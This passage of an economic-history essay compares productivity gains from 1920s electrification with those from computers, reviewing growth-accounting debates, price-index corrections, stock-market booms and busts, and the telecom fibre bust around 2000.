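David and Wright rely more on how widespread the surge was. TFP growth rose in 13 of 14 broad industry groups, and in the exception, transportation equipment, TFP had already been growing exceptionally fast. They drew Harberger's chart of each industry's contribution to TFP growth and got a nearly straight line, the pattern he likened to yeast. The ratio of capital to output fell in 15 of 17 groups in the 1920s, after rising in all 17 in 1899–1909. Industries that electrified more also tended to raise their output per unit of capital more. A change in so many industries at once is hard to explain by separate inventions in each.

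It could still have had a common cause other than electricity, and David and Wright name one. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the war, and Congress restricted it in 1921 and 1924. By the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think the changes in the labour market and electrification reinforced each other. Expensive labour gave employers more reason to reorganise their factories, and steady, experienced workers became more valuable on an electrified line, where one mistake could disrupt everything. Their account is persuasive, but it can't be used to divide the 5.1 percent between motors and wages.

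Evidence from other countries weakens the general claim that electrifying an industry raises its productivity. In *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou compared electricity use and labour productivity in 108 British industries in 1930 and 1935, and found a correlation that was moderate at best and weak on many measures. In a comparison of five countries, they also found that wider use of electricity was not always followed by faster growth. In Sweden, the wood and cork industry increased its motor capacity by 92 percent between 1920 and 1931, but its labour productivity grew only 0.3 percent a year in the 1920s. The chemical industry increased its capacity by 42 percent, and its labour productivity grew 11 percent a year.

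The British result is weaker evidence against the American story than it seems. Ristuccia and Solomou also show that European factories in the mid-1930s used about as much electricity per worker as American ones had in 1920, partly because British manufacturers paid roughly 50 percent more for it. Their test therefore covers Britain at about the stage where the American surge began, and in the middle of a world depression. Electricity per worker is also a better measure of progress than the electric share of horsepower. *Engines of Power* (2021), a study of how such technologies affect military strength, notes that German manufacturing went from 20 to 76 percent electric between 1907 and 1933, about as fast as American manufacturing, and still had lower productivity. It also cites later work by Petralia that did find a general productivity gain from electricity.

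Electrification plausibly explains a large part of the 1920s surge in manufacturing productivity, but the case for crediting it with national growth in the following decade is much weaker. Alexander Field calculated that manufacturing TFP growth halved to 2.6 percent a year in 1929–41, while TFP growth in the whole private economy outside farming rose slightly, from 2.0 to 2.3 percent. Growth outside the factories must therefore have sped up. Field attributes much of it to causes other than electrification, including organised industrial research and new roads, which made trucking and distribution more efficient.

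### Re-pricing Swedish motors

The finding that users outpaced equipment makers depends on the price index for electrical machinery. John Kendrick, whose estimates underlie the American figures, did not adjust for quality, and he warned that machinery had probably improved more than products such as lumber. His figures may therefore understate the makers' productivity.

Edquist (2008), in *Does Hedonic Price Indexing Change Our Interpretation of Economic History?*, tested this with prices for 2,121 motors of between 1 and 100 horsepower, taken from the price lists of Swedish and German manufacturers for 1900–35. For each pair of neighbouring years, he ran a regression that explained a motor's price by its speed, power, maximum voltage and the year it was on sale. The effect of the year is the price change for a motor of unchanged specification. Linking these changes gives a quality-adjusted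 index.

By this index, motor prices fell 13.2 percent a year in 1920–29. Swedish producer prices in general also fell steeply, but motors still became 4.8 percent a year cheaper relative to other goods. Deflating the industry's sales with the index puts its labour productivity growth at 12.1 percent a year, compared with 4.1 percent in American electrical machinery on Kendrick's figures. Edquist also built an index by matching similar models from one year to the next, a simpler method that many statistical agencies use, and it gave 10.8 percent.

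The 12 percent figure needs some care because it starts when motor prices were high, after soaring during the war. With the same price index, the makers' labour productivity fell 7.2 percent a year in 1913–19 and grew just 3 percent a year over the whole of 1913–35, so part of the boom was a recovery. The Swedish figures also use the total value of production, which includes the cost of materials, whereas the American ones use value added. Edquist also had to assume that the prices of other electrical equipment moved like those of these motors. He mentions that the Swedish makers may simply have improved faster.

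Still, an error smaller than the Swedish one would be enough to change the American ranking. If Kendrick's index missed quality improvement of about 1.6 percent a year, the equipment makers' true TFP growth was 5.1 percent, the manufacturing average. The correction would also lower users' TFP growth, but by less than 0.1 percentage points a year, because the whole cost of driving machinery was only about a twentieth of production costs. The surge among users is therefore a firm finding, but equipment makers may not have lagged behind them.

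### Electricity and radio shares

Share prices first reacted to electricity in 1878, before anyone could buy it. Shares in city gas companies fell when Edison announced that he had solved the problem of electric lighting. Investors had correctly identified an industry that electric light would hurt, but the announcement was about lamps and contained no information about what motors would do for factories forty years later.

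The great boom in electrical shares came in the late 1920s, after manufacturing productivity had already been growing quickly for several years. At the end of 1924, the Dow Jones index of industrial shares was only about as high as at its 1919 peak. Between March 1928 and September 1929, the index roughly doubled. General Electric's shares tripled, and those of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) rose about fivefold, although RCA had never paid a dividend on its ordinary shares. By the summer of 1932, the index had lost almost nine-tenths of its value and RCA more than 95 percent. Jovanovic and Rousseau have compared the stock markets of this period and the computer era.

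Stock prices were a poor guide to factory productivity. Anyone relying on them would have noticed the productivity surge at least five years late and looked in the wrong industries. Investors paid most for companies that supplied electricity, electrical equipment and radio, while the fastest measured gains were in oil refining, car making and rubber. RCA's price in particular reflected hopes for broadcasting, a new consumer product that had little to do with how factories drove their machines.

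Utility shares were more closely connected with the technology, but the way utilities raised money distorted their share prices. David and Wright describe how state regulation freed utilities from town governments and helped capital flow into holding companies, which owned the shares of many local utilities and ran them as regional networks. This made the networks larger and more efficient, but it also allowed debt to build up in layers. Suppose a utility worth $100 million has $50 million of bonds, so its shares are worth $50 million. A holding company borrows half the money to buy all the shares, so its own shares are worth $25 million. If the utility's value rises 10 percent, the lenders' claims do not change and the whole $10 million gain goes to the holding company's shareholders, whose shares rise 40 percent. If the utility's value falls 25 percent, those shareholders lose everything.

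Samuel Insull, who had merged Chicago's small utilities into one efficient system, built one of the largest utility holding companies. It collapsed in 1932. By then, American power stations burned about a fifth as much coal per kilowatt-hour as they had thirty years earlier.

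## Computers: which industries' productivity rose first

Productivity rose first in the industries that supplied computers, whereas electric power produced its clearest gains in the factories that bought motors. Output per worker in American computer manufacturing grew about 25 percent a year between 1972 and 1995, while national labour productivity grew 1.5 percent a year. National productivity growth picked up only after 1995, nearly half a century after the invention of the transistor. Economists then argued for years about whether the firms that bought computers had gained anything from them.

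### Solow's paradox

In 1987 Robert Solow, whose work underlies growth accounting, wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American firms had been spending heavily on computers for two decades, and national productivity growth had slowed over the same period. Some economists blamed expensive oil, but productivity growth stayed low after oil prices collapsed in the 1980s.

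Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel concluded in 1994 that there was no puzzle, because firms still owned too few computers to make much difference. They repeated the calculation in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000). In the early 1990s the stock of computer hardware grew about 17 percent a year but earned only 1.4 percent of income, so it added about a quarter of a percentage point a year to growth.

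That income share is an estimate, because no firm records what its computers earn. Oliner and Sichel assume that every kind of capital gives its owner the same net return, which was about 4 percent in 1997. A personal computer lost about 30 percent of its value to depreciation that year, and another 34 percent because new machines were getting cheaper. It therefore had to earn 4 + 30 + 34 = 68 cents for every dollar of its value to be worth buying, and the method assumes that it did.

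Computer makers were also too small to move the national figures. Their output averaged 0.9 percent of nonfarm business output in 1972–95, so their 25 percent annual growth added only 0.23 percentage points a year. But *Explaining a Productive Decade* (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh 2007) estimates that producers of information technology (IT), meaning computers, chips, software and communications equipment, provided 0.28 of the 0.42 percentage points of yearly growth in national total factor productivity (TFP) between 1973 and 1995. IT producers thus accounted for two-thirds of the country's TFP growth while Solow's paradox was at its height.

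Economists took about 13 years after Solow's remark to agree that IT was making a large contribution, according to *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026). They came to agree partly because the statistics improved. In 1996 the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles America's national accounts, adopted a measure of output that could track a rapid shift towards cheaper computers, and in 1999 it began to count software as investment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also widened its use of quality-adjusted prices.

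### The acceleration after 1995

In the mid-1990s chip makers began releasing a new generation of technology every two years instead of every three, and the prices of chips and computers fell faster. Firms responded by more than quadrupling their quality-adjusted investment in computers between 1995 and 1999. *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a growing consensus that falling IT prices were the key to the surge in national growth.

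The supplier industries' lead widened. Edquist and Henrekson calculate that output per worker in American computer making grew 24.3 percent a year in 1990–95 and 31.1 percent in 1996–2000. In communications equipment the rate rose from 18.3 to 20.8 percent, and in manufacturing as a whole from 3.7 to 4.5 percent. These figures overstate productivity growth at firms that assemble computers, because they include the full value of purchased parts. An assembler that fits a better chip appears more productive even if the chip maker was responsible for the whole improvement. The supplier industries still lead when purchased parts are excluded. Measured that way, output per worker in computers and electronics as a whole grew 26.6 percent a year in 1996–2003.

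Oliner, Sichel and Kevin Stiroh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, divide national labour productivity growth into its sources. The first row below is in percent a year and the others are in percentage points:

| | 1973–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth | 1.47 | 2.51 | 2.86 |
| TFP in supplier industries | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Capital deepening from IT | 0.46 | 1.09 | 0.61 |
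| TFP in all other industries | 0.15 | 0.36 | 1.17 |
| Other capital, skills and cyclical effects | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.57 |

Growth rose by 1.04 points between the first two periods. Supplier TFP and IT capital deepening together rose by 1.10 points, more than the whole acceleration. In their earlier study, Oliner and Sichel credited IT with about two-thirds of a one-point pickup between the first and second halves of the 1990s, with almost half a point from using IT and another quarter point from making computers and the chips inside them.

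### Gordon's objection

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, accepted that computer makers had become much more productive but doubted that their customers had. In *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions* (2000), he found the productivity revival only in the manufacture of durable goods, about 12 percent of the economy. He thought Solow's paradox still held in the other 88 percent, where firms had installed most of the computers.

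Gordon's argument depends on the business cycle, because output per hour rises temporarily when demand is booming and firms work their existing staff and equipment harder. He estimated that labour productivity growth rose by 1.35 percentage points between 1972–95 and 1995–99, and classed 0.54 points of that as temporary and 0.81 as lasting. He traced all of the lasting part to TFP growth in durable manufacturing. After subtracting the temporary part, he found that labour productivity growth had not risen in the rest of the economy, despite its heavy investment in computers.

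Gordon also argued that computers might disappoint because people had no more hours in which to use them. Computing power was getting cheaper at an unprecedented rate, but each further improvement was worth less. Much use of the internet also replaced something people already did, such as ordering from a catalogue or watching television. Paul David had predicted that computers, like electric motors, would raise productivity after a long delay, but Gordon thought their greatest benefits probably lay a decade or more in the past. He pointed out that purchases of computing power had responded more strongly to falling prices before 1987 than afterwards.

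Oliner and Sichel's calculation could not refute this, because it assumes that computers earned a normal return, and Gordon claimed that in most industries they had not. Economists using similar methods also differed widely on how much growth computer hardware had added in the late 1990s. Oliner and Sichel estimated about 0.6 percentage points a year, Karl Whelan more than 0.8, and Dale Jorgenson and Stiroh 0.36. Michael Kiley, who allowed for the disruption of installing new equipment, found that the contribution had been negative since the mid-1970s.

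Later events did not support Gordon's argument about the business cycle. The economy fell into recession in 2001 and firms cut their IT spending sharply, but labour productivity growth averaged 2.86 percent a year in 2000–06, faster than in the boom. Oliner and colleagues also tried to measure the cyclical effect directly, using changes in the length of the working week. They found that more intensive work added 0.13 percentage points a year to growth in 1995–2000, while disruption from installing so much new equipment subtracted 0.11, leaving a net effect close to zero.

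### The evidence from user industries

Stiroh (2001), in *Is IT Driving the U.S. Productivity Revival?*, looked for the users' gains industry by industry. Their location mattered because if one industry had produced the whole revival, a slowdown in that industry alone could end it. He found that the gains were widespread and linked to the use of IT. In a longer study in 2002, he classed an industry as an intensive user if IT made up an above-median share of its capital. IT suppliers and intensive users accounted for all of the revival that he could trace to particular industries.

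The 2007 study repeats the exercise for sixty industries. The table gives each group's contribution to labour productivity growth in private industry, in percentage points a year. The last row is the resulting growth rate, after allowing for workers who moved between industries with different productivity:

| | Share of value added, 2000–05 | 1988–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 supplier industries | 5% | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
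| 26 intensive users | 59% | 0.48 | 1.31 | 1.54 |
| 30 other industries | 36% | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| All private industry | 100% | 1.24 | 2.20 | 2.52 |

After 1995 the intensive users' contribution rose by about 0.8 points and the suppliers' by about 0.3. The contribution of the thirty other industries fell. A general boom would have raised it too, so a boom is unlikely to explain the intensive users' gain, even though that group is very broad.

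Gordon was closer to the truth about TFP. Highfill and Samuels note that Stiroh's 2002 study linked IT investment to growth in labour productivity but not to growth in TFP. Until 2000, then, users produced more per hour mostly because they had more equipment, and there was little sign that they were getting more out of it than it cost. TFP growth outside the supplier industries contributed 0.36 percentage points a year in 1995–2000, only 0.21 more than before.

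### Shops, wholesalers and the years after 2000

Among the industries that use computers, retailing and wholesaling made some of the largest gains. Labour productivity growth in retailing rose from 2.7 percent a year in 1988–95 to 4.7 percent in 1995–2000, then slowed to 4.0 percent after 2000. In wholesaling it rose from 2.2 to 5.4 percent, then slowed to 3.6 percent. Growth in finance, an official category that also includes property and leasing, sped up and then slowed slightly too. The McKinsey Global Institute concluded in 2001 that, apart from IT, these three industries had produced most of the revival in productivity growth.

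The further rise in national growth after 2000 therefore came from other industries. Labour productivity growth rose from 2.5 to 8.9 percent a year in the information industry, and it also rose in construction, utilities and non-durable manufacturing. In 37 of the 60 industries, growth either rose after 1995 and fell after 2000 or did the reverse. Barry Bosworth and Jack Triplett, who did similar work on services, put more emphasis on the continuing contribution of services.

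The largest change after 2000 was in the contribution of TFP outside the supplier industries, which more than tripled to 1.17 points a year. This looks like the delayed gain that David predicted. Basu and Fernald's *Information and communications technology as a general-purpose technology* argues that firms investing in IT divert people to reorganising and learning, which may lower their measured TFP at first and raise it only after a long lag. Basu and Fernald found American industry data consistent with this pattern.

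Oliner and colleagues found less support for a delayed payoff. Industries with more IT had larger increases in productivity growth in the late 1990s, but this link disappeared after 2000. Their test is demanding because it requires growth to speed up again, so industries such as retailing that simply kept most of their earlier gains count against the theory. They also found evidence for a rival explanation that Gordon proposed in 2003. The industries whose profits fell most between the late 1990s and 2001 tended to have the largest productivity gains afterwards, which suggests that some of those gains came from cost cutting, which firms can do only once. The TFP surge after 2000 was thus probably a mixture of delayed gains from computers and restructuring, and the industry data cannot show how much was due to each.

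### Why Europe's figures did not improve

European countries had fast-growing supplier industries too. Output per worker in communications equipment, the industry of Nokia and Ericsson, grew 19.9 percent a year in Finland and 25.0 percent in Sweden in 1996–2001. Yet growth in GDP per worker slowed in both countries, from 2.5 percent a year in 1990–95 to 1.9 percent in 1996–2001. It also fell in the European Union as a whole, from 2.0 to 1.3 percent, while in the United States it rose from 1.2 to 2.1 percent.

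Edquist and Henrekson reproduce a comparison by Bart van Ark and colleagues that shows where the two economies parted. The figures are yearly growth in labour productivity, in percent:

| | US 1990–95 | US 1995–2000 | EU 1990–95 | EU 1995–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT suppliers | 8.1 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| Services that use IT heavily | 1.9 | 5.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Manufacturers that use IT heavily | −0.3 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
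| All other industries | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Whole economy | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Productivity growth among IT suppliers rose by two percentage points in both America and Europe. The main difference was in services that used IT heavily, where productivity growth rose sharply in America and barely changed in Europe. Retailing, wholesaling and finance account for 0.9 of the 1.1 percentage points by which American productivity growth exceeded European growth in the late 1990s. Services that used IT heavily also made up a larger share of GDP in America, at 26 percent compared with 21 percent in Europe.

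European productivity growth fell because of industries that made little use of IT. They produced about two-thirds of European GDP, and their productivity growth dropped by 0.9 points. That took roughly 0.6 points off the total, which is more than the whole European slowdown. This problem was separate from Europe's failure to match the American gains in IT-using services.

One possible reason for the first failure is that the United States changed its laws and institutions sooner to let firms use the technology. Edquist and Henrekson mention this without testing it. Their comparison does show that a country's supplier industries can boom for years while its national productivity growth falls.

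### Did the price index create the suppliers' lead?

Measured productivity in computer making depends heavily on the quality-adjusted price index, but only a very large error in the index could explain the suppliers' lead. The index would have to overstate the improvement in computer quality by about 26 percentage points every year to bring American computer makers down to the manufacturing average in 1996–2000. For electrical machinery in the 1920s, a small error would have been enough to change the ranking.

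In the late 1990s, IT suppliers also had the fastest productivity growth in manufacturing in the United States, France and Sweden, which used hedonic price indexes for some IT products, and in Finland, Germany and Britain, which did not. Output per worker in computer making grew 21.2 percent a year in France, with hedonic prices, and 18.0 percent in Germany, without them. In Britain it grew only 7.5 percent a year, still the fastest rate in manufacturing. Edquist also found that applying one country's price index to another country's industry changes measured productivity a good deal, so the size of the lead is much less certain than the fact that IT suppliers led.

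The acceleration after 1995 is less certain. Oliner and Sichel inferred suppliers' TFP from falling prices, much as Crafts inferred steam's from falling costs, but prices can also fall because firms accept smaller profit margins. In 2000 they thought this unlikely because the profit margin of Intel, the largest chip maker, had risen from an average of 20 percent in 1990–95 to 25 percent in 1996–99. But in a 2006 study with Ana Aizcorbe, they found that chip makers' margins over cost had narrowed between 1995 and 2001. Some of the recorded jump in chip makers' contribution to national TFP growth, from 0.09 to 0.45 percentage points, must therefore reflect thinner margins.

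Other errors make the industries that used computers look less productive than they were. Many computers went to banks, shops and hospitals, whose output is hard to measure. Research on American finance and health care found that official figures had understated their productivity growth. The gap between suppliers and users was real but probably smaller than in the official figures.

### The productivity J-curve

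Official figures also miss much of the investment in training and reorganisation that makes computers useful, because national accounts usually record it as an ordinary cost. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows that this omission makes measured productivity growth too low while firms are making the investment and too high later, when they benefit from it.

Suppose an economy with a fixed workforce and fixed recorded capital produces 100 units a year. In years 2 and 3, firms take 5 percent of their workers off ordinary production to reorganise around computers. Recorded output falls to 95, but true output is still 100, because the reassigned workers produce 5 units of new capacity each year. In year 4 they return to their old jobs, and the 10 units of new capacity add 3 units a year to sales, raising recorded output to 103.

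Recorded TFP falls 5 percent in year 2 and then rises more than 8 percent in year 4, ending above its starting point. Its graph is shaped roughly like a J. True TFP never changes, because the extra 3 units are the return on 10 units of capital that the accounts left out.

Something like this seems to have happened around 2000. Oliner and colleagues estimated unrecorded investment on the assumption that firms build up intangible capital alongside their IT equipment. They found that it grew 12 percent a year in 1995–2000 and then shrank 4.6 percent a year in 2000–06. Including it raises labour productivity growth in 1995–2000 from 2.5 to 2.95 percent and lowers it in 2000–06 from 2.9 to 2.4 percent, so the apparent acceleration after 2000 becomes a slowdown. A separate series by Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Sichel, which covers firms' spending on research, brands and organisation, also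 slows sharply after 2000 but keeps growing at about 1 percent a year. The timing of the distortion is therefore fairly certain, but its size is not.

Kiley took the same idea to an extreme, estimating that computers' contribution was negative. He expected it to become positive, at about half a point a year, once the investment boom was over. Oliner and Sichel thought he had exaggerated how much firms would save when the boom ended, because much of the cost of computers, such as user support and upkeep, continues long after installation.

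Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that counting the intangible investment associated with computer hardware and software makes American TFP 15.9 percent higher than the official figure by the end of 2017. If they are right, the later overstatement of growth had still not offset the earlier understatement, possibly because firms kept starting new projects as old ones began to produce returns.

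The 15.9 percent figure is less certain than the mechanism, because the estimate of unrecorded investment comes from market values. The method compares firms' market values with the assets on their books, and measures how much extra market value goes with each extra dollar of computers or software. In 1997, Brynjolfsson and Shinkyu Yang estimated that each dollar of computer hardware came with about ten dollars of intangible investment. If a firm with $1 million of computers is worth $11 million more than a similar firm without them, the method treats the remaining $10 million as the value of training, software and reorganisation. Some of it may instead come from market power or from investors' excessive optimism.

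If share prices then fall and the $11 million becomes $6 million, the estimate of intangible capital drops from $10 million to $5 million, though the staff are just as well trained. Averaging over many years reduces this problem but cannot remove it. The correction also makes the productivity figures depend on share prices, so economists can no longer use them as an independent check on whether investors were right about computers.

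## Share prices and investment in the internet boom and bust

The index of the Nasdaq, the exchange where most young American technology companies listed their shares, quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000, then fell back to its 1996 level by October 2002. National productivity growth also rose during the boom, but it stayed high after the crash. Economists have offered several explanations of how a new technology moves share prices, and one of them starts with a slump 25 years before the internet boom.

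### The slump of the 1970s

American listed companies were worth 113 percent of GDP in 1968 but 45 percent in 1974, and stayed near that level for ten years. Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999), in *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market*, attribute the fall to computers. They argue that shares in large companies lost value because investors expected many of these companies, whose equipment, skills and habits suited older technology, to adapt badly. The companies that would gain from computers could not make up the loss because they were still private or did not exist yet. Microsoft, for example, went public in 1986.

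Suppose listed companies are worth $100 billion, and news of a technology cuts that to $70 billion while creating $40 billion of value in private start-ups. The nation's companies are now worth $110 billion, but the stock market is down 30 percent until the start-ups go public.

The later recovery fits this account. *Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000) reports that the market's value reached 132 percent of GDP in 1996. Companies that were already trading on the major exchanges in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise after 1981. Some of that turnover would have happened anyway, since companies that listed before 1935 were already losing 2.2 percent of their share of the market each year until the early 1970s. The rate rose to 3.4 percent a year after 1974. Over 28 years, a group of companies would keep about 54 percent of its share at the slower rate and 38 percent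 at the faster one. Computers may therefore have sped up a replacement of old companies that was already under way.

The main rival explanation for the 1973-74 stock market crash is the oil crisis. Alpanda and Peralta-Alva (2004), in *Oil Crisis, Energy-Saving Technological Change and the Stock Market Crash of 1973-74*, point out that share prices fell most steeply in the last quarter of 1973 and in 1974, straight after the OPEC oil embargo. Hobijn and Jovanovic had rejected oil as the cause because energy was a small part of most companies' costs. They also found that shares in oil-intensive industries fell no further than others, while shares in the industries that used the most IT fell furthest.

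Alpanda and Peralta-Alva accept that the size of an industry's energy bill barely predicts its loss of value, with a correlation of only 0.09 across manufacturing industries. They argue that expensive energy lowered company values by making existing machines obsolete, which depended on how much energy newer machines could save. Industries that later cut their energy costs most tended to lose more value, with a correlation of 0.41. In their model, energy prices cause a 25 percent fall in the value of American companies, over half of the actual fall. The result depends heavily on the model, since an earlier one by another economist had attributed only 2 percent of the decline to energy. Peralta-Alva had also calculated that computers good enough to cause the whole slump would have doubled investment, which did not happen.

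Oil explains the timing of the worst losses better than computers do. It cannot explain why the market began to decline in the late 1960s, but computers do not easily explain that either, because Intel invented its first microprocessor only in 1971. The two causes also overlap, since the machines that saved energy included computer-controlled tools. Whatever its cause, the slump was a poor early signal, because people in 1974 had little reason to connect a market falling during an oil crisis with computer chips.

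Jovanovic and Rousseau found no similar slump at the start of electrification in the early 1890s. They think this is probably because investors realised only gradually that electricity would work well, though railway shares also dominated the market at the time.

### New companies and old ones

If a new technology favours newcomers, new listings should bunch together while it spreads. Jovanovic and Rousseau found this pattern in the value of newly listed companies, which surged as a share of the whole market between 1895 and 1929 and again after 1977. The average age of the largest companies was flat or falling in the electricity and computer eras, whereas in the two decades after the Great Depression it rose by about a year every year because the same companies stayed on top. By 1999 Microsoft alone was worth more than 5 percent of GDP.

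Jovanovic and Rousseau also compared new listings, as a share of market value, with the whole economy's investment, as a share of its capital stock. In the electricity era the new-listings share was usually larger, especially in the 1890s. In the computer era it was smaller for most of the period and caught up rapidly only towards the end. One explanation is that computers were at first so expensive and hard to use that they held back both new and old companies.

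New listings are a poor guide to which industries will use a technology most. Across 15 manufacturing industries, the share of market value that came from new listings in 1890–1930 explained only 3 percent of the variation in how electrified each industry was by 1929. The equivalent figure for computers was 1 percent.

Evidence on individual companies is mixed too. Jovanovic and Rousseau compared the share prices of 2,218 companies from 1970 to 1975 with the later importance of IT in each company's industry. Among companies that had only just listed in 1970, those in industries where IT made up 20 percent of capital by 2001 typically had share prices about 30 percent lower in 1975 than those in industries where it made up 10 percent. That supports Greenwood and Jovanovic's theory, which also implies that the oldest companies should have suffered most. But among companies that had been listed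 for thirty years, the difference was only about 19 percent. Older companies in industries that came to use more IT did worse only over periods that ran to 1990 or 1995, by which time fewer than 1,000 of the companies were left in the sample.

In 1999 Greenwood and Jovanovic interpreted soaring share prices as a sign that investors expected higher profits, and hence faster productivity growth. In June 2000, three months after the Nasdaq's peak, Jovanovic still expected the surviving internet companies to more than make up for the failures. Companies that listed in the 1920s were worth nearly $1.5 trillion in 1998, almost as much as those that listed in the 1970s, although investors had put nearly four times as much money into the 1970s group. Jovanovic's prediction may be fair over seventy years, but it did not make internet shares good value in 2000. Productivity did grow faster, but the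 Nasdaq still lost about three-quarters of its value.

### A crash without irrational investors

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, argue that share prices can soar and collapse even when investors make no mistakes. They start from the fact that uncertainty about growth can make a share more valuable. In the earlier example, a share with a $5 dividend, a required return of 8 percent and expected growth of 3 percent was worth $100. If investors think that growth of 1 percent and growth of 5 percent are equally likely, the share would be worth $71 with slow growth and $167 with fast growth, so today it is worth the average, $119.

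Their model then works as follows:

1. A few small companies try the new technology while everyone else keeps the old one. Nobody knows whether it will raise productivity or lower it. Investors can protect themselves against failure by owning many other shares, so they demand no extra return for this risk.
2. Good results arrive. Expected profits rise, and the small companies' shares climb.
3. The same results make it more likely that the whole economy will switch to the technology. Because switching is costly and irreversible, it makes sense only when the expected gain is large enough to outweigh both the cost and the remaining uncertainty.
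4. As the switch gets closer, investors realise that a disappointment would now hurt every company at once, so owning many shares no longer protects them. They demand a higher return. All share prices fall, and those of the new companies fall furthest.
5. The economy switches, and national productivity starts to rise.

If the required return rises from 8 to 10 percent in step 4, the share in the example drops from $119 to $78, with no change in its expected dividends.

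Investors in the model do not expect the fall. Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories, and across all of them investors earned on average what they had expected. The boom and bust appeared only in the histories where the technology succeeded. Economic historians tend to study those cases, so they may see a regular pattern that nobody could have used to make money.

Pástor and Veronesi tested the model on the Nasdaq and on American railroads before the Civil War. Their main measure is beta, the average percentage move in a group of shares when the rest of the market moves 1 percent. Under the model, beta should rise sharply as the whole economy prepares to adopt the technology.

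| | Railroads | Internet |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in new-technology shares | 58% (June 1853 to October 1857) | about 75% (March 2000 to October 2002) |
| Fall in other shares | 34% | much smaller |
| Beta of new-technology shares | from 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856 | from 1.0 in 1997 to 2.0 in 2002 |
| Date of wide adoption, according to the model | about 1857 | 2002 |

The railroad test is the weaker of the two. Before 1848, no month has usable prices for more than five railroads, so the data cover the bust much better than any boom. The financial panic of 1857, which followed embezzlement at the Ohio Life Insurance and Trust Company, falling grain prices and a run of bank failures, could also explain the fall in share prices. Pástor and Veronesi reply that share prices had started falling months before the banks got into trouble. They have some independent evidence for their date, since railroad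 mileage more than tripled in the 1850s and the first railroad bridge over the Mississippi opened in 1856. Campbell and Turner found little support for the model in Britain's railway crash of the 1840s.

The internet test has a different problem, which is that the model has the whole old economy switch on a single date and gain nothing before then. Pástor and Veronesi put that date in 2002, partly because national TFP growth rose from an average of 1 percent a year over the three years to 2002 to 2.5 percent over the three years to 2004. But American shops and wholesalers had bought computers on a large scale and raised their output per hour well before 2000.

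Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, show that Pástor and Veronesi's clearest results depend heavily on assuming a single adoption date. In that version of the model, the economy decides in a fixed year whether to adopt the technology. Just before that year, a little good news can change the decision from never adopting to adopting immediately, so risk jumps and prices fall. If companies can instead adopt whenever they like, each piece of good news only brings the expected adoption date a little closer. Risk then rises gradually, the effect of higher profits always outweighs it, and share prices climb steadily without a crash.

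Pástor and Veronesi had also solved the version with free timing and reported very similar results, but they showed only the ratio of market value to book value, the recorded value of a company's assets. That ratio does rise and fall, but Gutierrez and Ready used the original code to show that it falls because the companies' assets grow so fast, while their share prices keep rising. They found no crash in sixteen other combinations of settings, though they could produce one with settings they consider implausible.

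Gutierrez and Ready also checked profits. If rising risk caused the dot-com crash, share prices should have fallen while profits were still improving. But among the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest share prices relative to sales, both forecast and reported profits fell along with share prices. Profits in the wider economy had weakened earlier. According to *Economic Repercussions of the Stock Market Bubble*, a study by Congress's Joint Economic Committee, American companies' after-tax profits peaked in 1997 and fell by an average of 1.9 percent a year through 2000, while share prices kept rising.

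The risk explanation therefore seems unlikely to account for most of the crash. But the doubling of the Nasdaq's beta still needs explaining, and uncertainty may well have helped push prices up before it. Pástor and Veronesi allow that irrationality could have played a part, and acknowledge that their model does not address the most visible waste of the boom, billions of dollars' worth of optical fibre that was still unused in 2009.

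### Fibre and the traffic that never came

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) traces the American telecom boom that began in 1997 to new technology and new regulation. These changes made the market very hard to forecast, and the forecasts turned out to be highly inaccurate.

One of the worst errors was the claim, repeated by officials, journalists and executives, that internet traffic was doubling every three months or every hundred days. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that it was growing by about 100 percent a year, which was still unprecedented. At that rate, traffic grows 16-fold in four years, compared with about 25,000-fold if it doubles every hundred days. A company that planned its network four years ahead using the popular figure would have provided more than a thousand times as much capacity as its customers were going to use.

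A Commerce Department paper of April 1998 repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, traces the figure's source. The Commerce paper called it an estimate by UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers, and cited a paper by the company Inktomi, which attributed it to Mike O'Dell of UUNET. Three days later, Odlyzko added that O'Dell and a colleague had mostly been talking about the growth of capacity on UUNET's own network, which the claim had turned into growth in use of the whole public internet.

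Equipment makers' revenue was no better a guide. Sales of cable and switches in 1999 depended on what network companies believed about future traffic, so strong sales seemed to confirm the forecasts but were not independent evidence for them. Some of the accounts were also false. WorldCom, which owned UUNET, admitted in June 2002 that it had recorded $3.8 billion of running costs as investment, which made both its profits and its building programme look bigger.

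Noam (2006) puts the telecom industry's debts worldwide at more than $1 trillion and the fall in its share values at $4 trillion. Its capital investment halved, equipment manufacturing collapsed, and the industry began to stabilise only in 2004. The bust went beyond telecom. American companies' spending on computers, software and communications equipment grew 24 percent a year in real terms in 1995–2000, shrank by nearly 11 percent in 2001, and was growing by 21 percent again in 2003.

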